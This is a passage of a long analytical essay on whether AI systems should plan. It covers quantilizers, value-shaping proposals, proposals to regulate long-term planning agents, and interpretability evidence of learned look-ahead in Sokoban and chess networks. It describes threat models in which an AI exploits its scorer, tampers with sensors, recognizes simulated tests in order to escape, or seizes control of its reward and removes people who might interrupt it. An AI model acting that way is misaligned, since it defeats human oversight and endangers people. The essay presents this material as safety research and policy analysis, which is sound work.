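A 1% risk of catastrophe may be acceptable for one decision, but over 100 independent decisions it gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. The problem is worse for long plans if the quantilizer chooses each step separately. A particular five-step sequence may be extremely rare in human behaviour, but if q is 1% and every step scores well, its probability can rise by a factor of 100 at each step, or ten billion in total. Taylor's guarantee still holds if the quantilizer draws the whole plan at once, but the system must then decide in advance how to respond to everything that might happen.

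Users can also weaken the guarantee, even if the quantilizer works as designed. A user who dislikes the first plan may ask for more and keep the best of 100, which adds to the search. With q at 1%, that selection can raise the probability of a catastrophic plan by a factor of up to 10,000.

### A planner with different aims

Turner's own alternative still involves planning but changes what the planner wants. He illustrates it with "value-child", the boy who cares about working hard rather than about his mother's opinion of his work. On value-child's first day at school, his friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that he will still be thinking about the game in the maths lesson and will learn less. He works out that the conversation is the cause, looks for a way to leave it, and asks another boy about the third homework problem while walking off.

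The boy used a world model and acted on what he predicted. But he started with a particular problem and looked for a way to fix it, and he never searched for the plan he would rate highest. Turner thinks a capable AI could be motivated in a similar way. Its values would be learned influences on its decisions, which he calls "shards", and each would become active in certain situations.

If this works, the AI would keep nearly all the benefits of planning. Turner also thinks its values would not have to be perfect. He imagines having a flaw that takes over all his decisions whenever he sees a certain QR code, and thinks his life would probably turn out much the same, since the flaw would otherwise be inactive. But in an exhaustive search, one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin the result. Turner had sketched a way to train an AI to value diamonds, but nobody had shown that it works.

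#### Whether the right values went in

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later co-wrote the MONA paper, accepted Turner's criticism of systems that search a large space of plans. But he asked how the alternative would avoid a more general risk. He argued that something must have strongly selected a capable AI's plans, however the AI works inside, and that the outcome will be bad if whatever selected them differs slightly from what people wanted. As an example, he imagined an "almost-value-child", a boy who values challenges that require hard work and so signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

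Shah thought such mistakes could easily happen in training. A trainer might mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one and reward the AI for it, and the AI could come to value pictures. Or the reward might strengthen the thought of pretty, transparent rocks, which would lead to diamonds at first and later to a universe full of quartz. He added that considering only two or three plans gives no safety by itself, because it still matters where those plans came from. Using plans similar to ones people had already tried would help for a while, but people would eventually want new ones.

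Steven Byrnes made a similar objection. He imagines a programmer who wants diamonds and builds an AI that also wants diamonds, but the two have different ideas of what counts as a diamond. The AI thinks of what it considers a wonderful new way to make diamonds, which the programmer sees as exploiting a loophole. In Byrnes's view, leaving the programmer out of the description only hides this conflict, which remains "just off-stage".

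Turner answered that Shah was treating a design that is almost impossible to align as just another difficult one. He argued that an AI successfully made to care about diamonds makes diamonds, whereas one made to care about a scorer's opinion of its plans looks for ways to get a high opinion, even if the scorer cares about diamonds. He added that small differences in values need not be disastrous, since an AI with Shah's present values would be about as good as one with the values he would reach after ideal reflection. Shah replied that this was no help if the AI had the wrong values to begin with. A diamond value with one clause missing might do little harm, but an AI that valued pictures of diamonds would direct all its planning towards pictures.

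Charles Foster, another participant, tried to make the comparison precise. Aiming an AI at high scores requires developers both to make the AI pursue the scores and to build a scorer it can't exploit, while value-child requires only that the AI care about the right thing.

Shah agreed that this counted in favour of value-child, but he thought both tasks were hard for the same reason, which is that they require judging an AI's plans accurately. He argued that developers who can't do this will sometimes reward the wrong plans and so instil the wrong values, while those who can already have a reliable scorer. He admitted that 80% of a solution might be enough to instil good values, while a scorer under attack might need more than 99%.

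The case for value-child depends largely on that gap. There is some reason to expect one, because an AI that acquires good values early in training has no motive to look for errors in the trainer's judgment. But Gao and colleagues also found over-optimization during training, so a system trained on a reward that is wrong a fifth of the time may well learn the errors. Nobody has measured how accurate the rewards must be.

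Foster still found value-child more promising on balance, while Shah thought the matter unclear. For tasks where people don't yet know what they want, such as help with philosophy, Shah would have preferred a system that aims at scores, because a judge's assessments can change later. Both agreed that the most promising way to judge plans was to look inside the network for the reasons behind them.

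Turner himself described how selection by score could return within a single mind. A person's desire for luxury may lead them to consider buying a golden laptop, and to emphasize how much the purchase would help the economy so that it appeals to their wish to help others. The wish to help others then acts as the scorer, and the desire for luxury drives a search for plans that exploit it. Turner expects this to disappear once an agent is intelligent enough to settle such conflicts internally.

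#### Values that cannot tell the difference

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a harder case, in which an AI cannot distinguish what it values from an imitation. Its example is the Fermat test, which checks whether n is prime by picking a smaller number a and testing whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, whichever a is picked. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

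Suppose someone knows primes only as numbers that pass this test, and looks for a large one with a property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers. They may well find a Carmichael number, even though they wanted a prime and weren't trying to fool anyone. Similarly, an AI might form its idea of a happy person from sensor readings that look the same when something has tampered with the sensors. Like value-child, it would sincerely want people to be happy, but it could still choose to tamper with the sensors.

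Mathematicians eventually found better tests for primes, and ARC knew of no clear case in which an efficient test is impossible. Even so, it estimated only about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart in a way that rules out sensor tampering. If they can't, and if planning against a learned predictor is an effective way to make decisions, then researchers trying to shape an AI's values face the same problem, because developers will either build such planning explicitly or train systems that need to do it internally.

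Designers could then go back to adding sensors to try to make tampering harder than the task itself. ARC suggests treating any set of records as suspect if tampering could plausibly have produced it. It is still reluctant to depend on this defence, but accepts that the problem may stay manageable for a long time, perhaps even with fairly superhuman systems.

### Which designs avoid planning

Christiano's premise is too strong for tasks that people already do well. Imitation can supply plans for these tasks without search at run time, and a quantilizer can improve on them with a known limit on the risk if the source is good enough. The premise still holds for plans much better than people's. MONA needs an overseer who can see the value of each step, and Scientist AI leaves the choice of a plan to somebody else. Nobody has a tested method of producing value-child.

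| Design | Avoids or restrains planning | Main cost | How selection by score can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure imitation | Avoids programmed planning, but may reproduce people's comparisons | Plans stay near human level | Requests for "excellent" plans; repeated training on the best outputs |
| Scientist AI asked only for explanations and forecasts | Avoids choosing plans | People have to decide and act | A script or user compares its forecasts for many plans |
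| Scientist AI asked for the best plan | Does not avoid planning | Loses the separation between explaining and choosing | The inference machine makes the comparison |
| Engineer AI | Restrains planning with a proof of safety | Only designs with a checkable proof qualify | The search favours hazards missing from the world model |
| MONA | Restrains which plans training rewards | Loses good steps that the overseer doesn't recognize | A single step exploits the overseer; approval comes to depend on results |
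| Quantilizer | Restrains how strongly the system selects | Rarely finds plans that are very rare in the trusted distribution | Small q, repeated draws or separate choices at each step |
| Value-child | Restrains what the planner aims for | Needs a way to instil the right values | Training rewards errors; one value exploits another |

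## Whether developers could agree not to build planners

Most of these designs have drawbacks for their users, who may have to settle for plans no better than people's or wait while somebody decides. A developer who accepts such drawbacks alone may lose customers to a rival who doesn't. Christiano's other solution, in which people persuade one another not to build planners because of the danger, therefore depends on many developers holding back at the same time.

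### What an agreement would have to cover

An agreement not to build planners would only need to cover systems that outperform people at making long plans for acting in the world. It could exempt navigation devices and chess engines. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the paper that proposed Scientist AI, supports drawing the line there, on the grounds that any AI plan to take control of humanity would probably be complex and take a long time to carry out. The agreement would have to last until somebody found a safe way to build such systems, and nobody knows when that will be. It would also have to include everyone able to build them and provide a way to detect violations.

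Suppose that means ten developers, each with a 95% chance of keeping the agreement. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require each developer to be 99.5% reliable. If 95% is each developer's chance of complying for one year, and the years are also independent, the chance that all ten comply for ten years is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

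Real developers don't decide independently, since they may face the same law and watch what the others do. If each of ten developers has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is 95% if they would all cheat in the same circumstances, but only 50% if the circumstances in which each would cheat never overlap. An agreement in which each member avoids building planners only as long as the others do makes their decisions more correlated. It gives each member a reason not to cheat first, but a single breach can end it.

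The number of developers who could build a planner is also likely to grow. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the computing cost of running a given AI workload is falling by at least a factor of four each year. If that continues, a workload that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. The estimate covers running a model rather than training one, but adding a search to an existing model mostly means running it many times. If 100 developers each have a 95% chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all of them comply that year is again 0.6%.

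### Incentives to build planners

Carlsmith's argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe has six premises, one of which is that there will be strong incentives to build planners. He thinks the main incentive is usefulness. Designing an experiment, selling a product or winning an election means finding actions that lead to a particular result, often in a new situation that allows little trial and error. Planning might also be the cheapest way to automate tasks that could be done without it. Carlsmith compares this to a world in which the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood. Nobody there wants a flammable table, but the demand for tables still gives manufacturers a reason to make flammable ones.

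He also had doubts. Translation and protein classification don't seem to need planning, and specialized systems may need little of it. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting that AI will need whatever ability humans use for a task, and AlphaStar may be an example. He also doubted it because AI systems in 2021 mostly didn't plan with a broad understanding of the world, but that reason is weaker now that models like R1-Zero have learned to try out alternatives in writing.

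Economic pressure would also work against designs that keep people in charge of decisions. Genewein and colleagues expect that as AI makes more intellectual work cheap, tasks that still need people will become bottlenecks, and the pressure to automate them will rise. For example, if an AI takes an hour to draft a plan and a manager takes an hour to check it, checking takes up half the total time. Once the AI needs only six minutes, checking takes up 91%. Scientist AI and MONA both depend on a person at that stage, so they would look more expensive as the AI improved.

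Byrnes expects that if systems built with reinforcement learning and search turned out not to want anything in the long term, researchers would treat that as a defect and keep working until they had fixed it, because they want AI that can complete ambitious projects. He points out that nobody would have landed on the moon if people hadn't wanted to. He offers no survey of researchers to support this prediction, but LeCun's proposal for a machine that plans with a world model is an example of what he means.

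### Reasons to hold back

The builder of an uncontrollable planner could not escape the harm it caused, so even a selfish company has a reason not to build one. That reason weakens as more rivals build them. Suppose a company believes that each advanced planner has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would kill its staff and owners along with everyone else. If nobody else builds one, abstaining removes the entire 10% risk. If nine rivals have already built one each, and the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is already 61%. A tenth planner would raise it to 65%, so abstaining avoids only 4 percentage points of risk. Self-preservation can therefore help sustain an agreement not to build planners, but it gives companies much less reason to return to one that has broken down.

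Developers will also disagree about the danger, and the one who thinks the danger is smallest is the most likely to build. If ten developers make estimates that are right on average, with normally distributed errors, the lowest estimate will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too low. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to developers instead of plans. Better evidence would help by bringing the estimates closer together.

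Scientists have agreed to pause risky research before. In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the resulting microbes might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they replaced the moratorium with containment rules and resumed most of the work. Like the builders of a dangerous planner, these biologists would have been among the first victims of an accident. But they could say exactly which experiments they meant, few of them had products to sell, and they waited only months for an acceptable safety method, whereas developers who gave up planners would be waiting for a method that nobody has yet.

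The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less encouraging precedent. Its members promised not to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but they set up no inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. The purpose of planning software is just as hard to identify, since a program that picks the best of 1,000 delivery schedules needs few changes to pick the best of 1,000 plans for something else. Planners would be harder to ban than biological weapons in one respect, because almost any business could use better plans, whereas many armies saw little use for a weapon that acts slowly and may infect their own side.

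### A ban on long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) makes the most specific proposal, that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The paper defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period.

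This is close to plan search by the four marks, with a long horizon added, but the word "designed" affects what the ban would cover. The lead author, Michael Cohen, said in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, that the central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning for long-term goals. The ban would therefore cover such an agent even if it never compared two plans, but it might not cover a network that learned to plan as a by-product of predicting text, since nobody designed it to plan.

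#### Why they want a ban instead of tests

Cohen's case for a ban rests on two claims. A very advanced reinforcement learner will be extremely good at maximizing its reward, and truly maximizing reward requires removing anything that might interrupt it, including people. He called this version slightly too simple. In the fuller argument, he assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, gathers information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and cannot rule out that interfering with its own reward signal would bring it more reward. He also assumes that the agent wouldn't give up much by trying this and is in a position to succeed. Under these assumptions, he expects it to take control of the reward and then use its resources to protect that control.

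Regulators usually test dangerous products, but Cohen and colleagues think testing is unlikely to reveal these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. A realistic test would give the agent a real opportunity to escape, while a simulated one works only if the agent doesn't recognize the simulation. Cohen warned that simulated tests might work for years, with hundreds of papers confirming this, and then fail on the first system that recognized them.

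The ban would therefore apply before training. Regulators would list the capabilities that would let an agent escape human control, estimate the computing resources and kind of training needed to produce them, and refuse permission for training above that level. They would also control access to the resources. Smaller systems would be exempt, and Cohen would exempt pure imitators of people however capable they became, because he doesn't expect them to use their abilities for radically superhuman ends. For other countries, he suggested verified treaties or limits on access to hardware. He would relax the rules as researchers learned to build such agents safely.

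Cohen also wants to allow agents with short horizons. In one of his designs, a reinforcement learner works with a person in a sealed room, and its episode ends before the door opens. It maximizes only the reward within the episode, so it has no incentive to influence anything outside the room. He accepts that such an agent would be inconvenient for many businesses because it couldn't interact rapidly with the economy.

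#### Objections

Some of the banned agents would be harmless, or even "magnificent", as Cohen put it. He still defends the ban because he doubts that researchers will soon be able to identify precisely which agents are dangerous, and he thinks waiting until they can would be too risky. A developer that believes its own design is harmless will find this hard to accept, and the regulator will have no test to show whether the developer is right.

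Osogami agrees that nobody should build these agents but objects to how regulators would identify them. The only specific measure he finds in the *Science* paper is training computation, but many agents owe much of their ability to computation at run time. The exemption for imitators makes this problem worse. Cohen himself thinks it plausible that somebody could retrain an imitator towards another objective and bring out abilities it doesn't show while copying people. If so, a company could legally train a large imitator and then turn it into a planner with comparatively little extra computation.

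Any such law would also face political resistance. Cohen described academics as very divided. In his experience, those who disagree mostly call the argument speculative or say they worry more about something else, without disputing either of his claims. California's SB 1047, a much milder bill, would have made developers liable for AI disasters such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage. Investors and some academics strongly opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

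### Limits on autonomy

Osogami's alternative is to limit how many actions an agent may take in a row by itself. This is easier to check than a ban on planning, because developers decide in advance which actions an agent can take, and the agent can record each one for an inspector to count. Other safety rules require regulators to judge whether an agent has left the world in a harmful state, which is much harder to observe. But the limit doesn't restrict a large search that ends in one action, as in the earlier example of a single recommendation.

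Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would measure autonomy inside the model instead. They divide agency into three qualities: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it works without asking people, and how persistently it pursues a goal after setbacks. For each quality, developers would train a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the quality from the network's activations. They could then change the quality by adjusting the activations h while the model runs,

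h ← h + αv,

where v is the direction that the probe associates with, say, persistence, and α sets the size of the adjustment. A control program would vary α until a second probe showed the desired level, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Regulators could set different limits for different uses. An agent that helps to run a power station might be allowed to persist with a task but not to act without asking. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings, and governments could prohibit any agent above a fixed ceiling. An agent's activations may be harder to disguise than its answers, which would give probes an advantage over watching behaviour. But Boddy and Joseph have not tested whether the probes work, and their three qualities are a poor guide to whether a system searches. A model with low readings on all three could still write 1,000 plans for an outside program to score, and a stubborn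 policy that never compares plans could have high readings.

### How anyone would notice a breach

An inspector who sees only a finished plan can't tell whether a system chose it from a million candidates or wrote it in one attempt. Rules therefore have to be based on something easier to measure.

| What the rule measures | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in training | Large training runs of every kind | Search added later; efficient models that need less training |
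| Computation at run time | Very large searches in one place | Searches split among many users; stored results that someone reuses |
| Tool use | Systems that act on the world themselves | Planners whose plans people carry out |
| Length of unattended work | Agents on long tasks, whether or not they plan | A huge search that ends in one recommendation |
| Training method | Reinforcement learning on long-term results | Search around an imitator; planning learned from text |
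| Program code | Programmed tree search and best-of-n | Planning inside the network; scripts that customers write |

Training computation is popular with regulators because they can estimate it from two numbers. A common formula is 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25. Such a threshold applies equally to imitators and planners, and it becomes less effective over time. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed for a given level of performance has been falling by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model as good as Llama 3.1 would need only about 4 × 10^24 operations two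 years later, which is below the threshold.

A limit on training computation is even less useful for detecting search. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so having Llama 3.1 write 1,000 plans of 1,000 tokens each takes about 8 × 10^17 operations, less than a forty-millionth of the computation used to train it. A regulator could set a separate limit for run time, but Osogami points out that it is often unclear where one run ends and the next begins, especially when agents store results for one another or keep learning while they work.

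Inspecting the code of each component may not be enough either. Carlsmith describes a company that automates its chief executive's planning with several systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks. None of these systems has to be a planner by itself, but together they search over plans, so an inspector would have to know how the company had connected them.

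A regulator could combine several criteria, for example by requiring a licence for any system that had a large training run and was allowed to work unattended for more than an hour. This would be harder to evade, but it would cover many products that do no dangerous planning, and their makers would have reason to oppose it. Inspectors would need access inside the company to check the training method or the connections between systems.

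### Restraint in 2026

Developers showed more willingness to slow down in 2026 than the incentives Carlsmith describes might suggest. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement prompted by the prospect that AI might soon automate AI research. They said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not call for an immediate halt.

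On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to pace its development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. Rivals can evidently persuade one another quickly when they are asked only for an endorsement.

The US government preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments to AI safety practices. In early December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported the first deadlines. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls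 should ensure, among other things, that models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. That would limit what a model does with its tools, but a model that stayed within its permissions could still compare plans in its written reasoning. President Trump did not want the accord to slow anything down. In September, the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* reported that he had promised not to hold the technology back.

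On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to stricter safety requirements rather than an incident, and that smaller research projects continued. A company can slow down without an agreement, at least for a few weeks. But models learn mostly by imitation during pretraining, so Anthropic postponed the part of training that has least to do with planning.

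Amodei also asked for federal law because he didn't think voluntary measures would ensure that everyone complied. Under his proposal, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help improve the next one, and regulators could extend the wait. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded the same day by proposing a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would be raised as safety methods improve. They suggested tracking capability with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. UA.News notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Even if they all calculated it the same way, it would not show whether a model searches for high-scoring plans, because it measures only prediction.

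Competition law is another obstacle. If rivals agree to slow down, authorities may treat them as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A private agreement to keep planners off the market could raise the same question, so developers would probably need a law even if they all wanted to abstain. Such a law would have opponents. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He means that established companies would be using regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

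These measures concern the pace of development, the capability of models and the checks on companies, and none of them bans planning. A developer could comply with the accord and with Amodei's waiting period while building a full plan search. Amodei's proposals would, however, give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which would let them read a company's search code and see what the company rewards in training. They could not tell from either whether a network had learned to plan by itself.

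## Whether networks learn to plan without being programmed to

To tell whether a trained network has learned to plan, researchers have to work out what it computes with its millions or billions of numbers. They have recently begun to do this for small networks. Before that, people could only argue about what training was likely to produce.

### Why training might produce a planner

Hubinger and colleagues gave several reasons in 2019, and the main one was variety. Suppose a network must handle N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. Training can apply a limited amount of optimization, P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the range of remaining possibilities. If training spends all of it on tuning responses, each situation gets P/N bits. Alternatively, training could spend x bits on building an optimizer inside the network, which then adds f(x) bits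 of its own in whatever situation comes up. Each situation then gets

(P − x)/N + f(x).

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building an optimizer uses 500 of them and adds 20 bits whenever it runs. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives each kind 1,000/10 = 100 bits, while building the optimizer and using the other 500 bits for tuning gives each kind 500/10 + 20 = 70. With 1,000 kinds, tuning alone gives each kind 1 bit, while the optimizer and the remaining tuning give 20.5. A network that does one narrow job may therefore do best with fixed responses, while a general-purpose assistant has much more use for a planner.

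They also pointed out that a search procedure can be short. The rules of chess and an instruction to try out moves and keep the best would fit on a few pages, but a list of good moves for every position would be too long to store. If training favours simple solutions, it may favour search. A network that learns to plan by imitating people might use the same procedure for other purposes.

Hubinger and colleagues thought that programming search into a system might reduce the pressure on its network to learn search. AlphaZero's network, for example, gets a tree search from the program around it, so learning its own would be less useful. A developer who removes the programmed search to avoid planning, but still trains for the same results, may increase the pressure on the network to learn a search of its own. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

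A learned planner would also score plans by a standard that nobody wrote. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger stressed the difference between the loss function, which developers use to train a model, and the objective that the model learns to follow. For example, a delivery network trained to be punctual might learn to compare routes by distance, because the shortest route was usually the quickest in training.

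### Why it might not

The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* disputes the argument that training favors search because search is a compact procedure. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, works on a network of fixed size, which performs about the same number of operations for each output however long its procedure takes to describe, so compactness saves nothing. Search also uses operations on plans that the network will reject, when it could have used them to recognize good plans directly.

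Some arithmetic supports this. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations for each token. The planner in the earlier example chose from ten actions at each step, so it had 10^20 possible twenty-step plans. Even if checking a plan took a single operation, for each token the model could check only two in every billion plans. A network's layers also work one after another, so if each step of look-ahead took one layer, a 15-layer network could look at most 15 steps ahead.

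But this rules out only a large search. A network could still come up with three or four promising plans and compare them, and then most of its skill would lie in thinking of good candidates. Researchers who expect learned search also reply that it could be efficient, because the network could apply one general routine to any subproblem, just as a person can plan both a party and a shipment of books. The network would then need only one copy of the routine, however many kinds of task it faced.

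It is unclear how well such a routine could compete with specialized rules. Stockfish's methods for judging who is winning would be of little use if the aim were to keep as many pawns as possible. The essay grants that nobody really knows what kinds of procedure gradient descent favours in realistic settings, so it concludes only that search is less likely than many alignment researchers believe.

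### Why a world model is not yet a planner

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind settled part of the question by proving that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Imagine a robot whose gripper sometimes drops the cup it is lifting. A researcher has the robot press one of two buttons to choose its goal, which is either to succeed in at most k of the next 100 attempts or to succeed in more than k. A competent robot picks whichever goal is more likely to come true. If it switches buttons when the researcher raises k to about 70, this implies that the gripper works about 70% of the time. By asking similar questions about every action and every result, the researcher can reconstruct a complete world model.

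The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals and fails less often. Richens and colleagues assume a finite environment that the agent can fully observe and whose rules stay the same. They also show that the result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. You can work out how fast trains run from a railway timetable, although the timetable calculates nothing. Similarly, the robot might have stored the right button for each question as a habit. A system can also predict results without choosing anything, as weather forecasting systems do. The theorem concerns only prediction, which is one of the four marks of plan search.

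### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers have to look inside the network to settle this, and some findings count for much more than others. From weakest to strongest, they can show:

- **Decoding.** The network's activations contain information about its future steps.
- **Use.** Changing this information changes what the network does.
- **Comparison.** The network represents several courses of action, and its choice depends on where each would lead.
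- **Redirection.** When researchers change the goal inside the network, it produces a new plan that suits the new goal.

Researchers can establish that a network looks ahead by decoding future steps from its internal activity and showing that it uses them to choose what to do now. To establish that it searches for plans, they must also show that it compares alternatives. If they could redirect the network to a new goal, that would show that it stores its goal separately from its methods for reaching it, as a navigation device does with a destination.

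Decoding is the easiest evidence of planning to produce, but it is also the easiest to misread. Researchers usually decode with a probe trained on the model's activations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict a much later number from the model's activations, although writing the sequence takes no planning. In another example, a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", but it would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

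A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, or compute the answer itself from a description of the situation. Researchers can check for the second problem by training the same kind of probe on the raw input or on an untrained network. To find out whether the network uses the information, they have to change that information inside the network and see whether its output changes.

### A network that pushes boxes

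The most complete evidence comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Thinking ahead helps because a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck in a corner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without programmed search or a separate world model. Its design helped somewhat, since it runs three rounds of computation before each move, keeps an internal state between moves, and stores that state in a grid that matches the eight-by-eight board.

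Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side, and whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. The probes were far more accurate when they used the agent's activations than when they used the board itself. Their predictions for the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

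The researchers could also see these routes develop from one round of computation to the next. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. This looks like bidirectional search, which can greatly reduce the number of routes to check. With three options at each step, there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible ten-step routes from one end, but searching five steps from each end involves only 2 × 3^5, or 486. In some levels, the probes first showed a short route that was blocked and then a longer one that avoided the obstacle. In others, the agent's plan switched a box to a different target.

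To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then altered its activations so that squares on the short route looked unused and the start of the long route looked like part of the plan. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of trials. In levels where the choice was which way to push a box, it pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of trials. Random changes of similar size had the same effect in only 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

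When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves at the start, its decoded plans also kept improving over the 15 extra rounds of computation. An agent that reacted by fixed rules would gain little from waiting. During training, the agent began to solve more levels with extra time at about the same point as its plans became decodable. In 2024, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar Sokoban agent had learned to give itself this time by pacing in circles before difficult levels.

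Decoding and use are therefore well established for this agent. The evidence for comparison is weaker because it comes from individual levels in which the agent seemed to reject one route for another. The interventions changed the agent's route but not its goal, so they show only part of redirection. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

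### Looking ahead in chess

The chess network that reached grandmaster level without a programmed search might have been searching internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigated this in a comparable network from Leela Chess Zero, with its tree search switched off. The network has 109 million parameters. Nobody programmed it to look ahead, but it learned to reproduce the results of tree searches recorded from an earlier version.

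The researchers expected to find look-ahead mainly in difficult positions, so they started with 900,000 chess puzzles and removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong. This left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to a square where Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate. A player has to think of the rook move to see why the knight move is good.

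A probe could identify where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Jenner and colleagues then tested whether Leela used this information by *activation patching*, replacing some of a network's activations with those it produces for a slightly different input. Patching the square where the second move would land reduced the log odds Leela gave the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's own square and the square altered in the input, patching even the most influential other square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

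Jenner and colleagues also found a connection in Leela that often carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's square. It is one of about 1.5 million numbers of the same kind. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. But these experiments followed one line of play at a time and did not test whether Leela compares several.

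Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, took up that question and also looked further ahead. Cruz found information in the network about moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves. The seventh is the player's own fourth move. The probe was quite inaccurate for that move, though still better than on an untrained network.

Cruz chose 609 chess puzzles in which Leela was almost equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Patching the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This would be expected if the network evaluated first moves partly by what they lead to. But Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The network seemed to process different types of position differently, and one of its main look-ahead mechanisms was much more active when checkmate was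 near.

#### When the network finds the move and plays another

A network can look ahead without acting on what it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have played if it had stopped after each of its layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first after an intermediate layer but not after the last. The tests that Jenner and colleagues had used gave similar results on these puzzles, so Leela was still looking ahead.

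In 87.3% of these puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually preferred a quiet move. Its later layers put more weight on safe play, such as protecting the king, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

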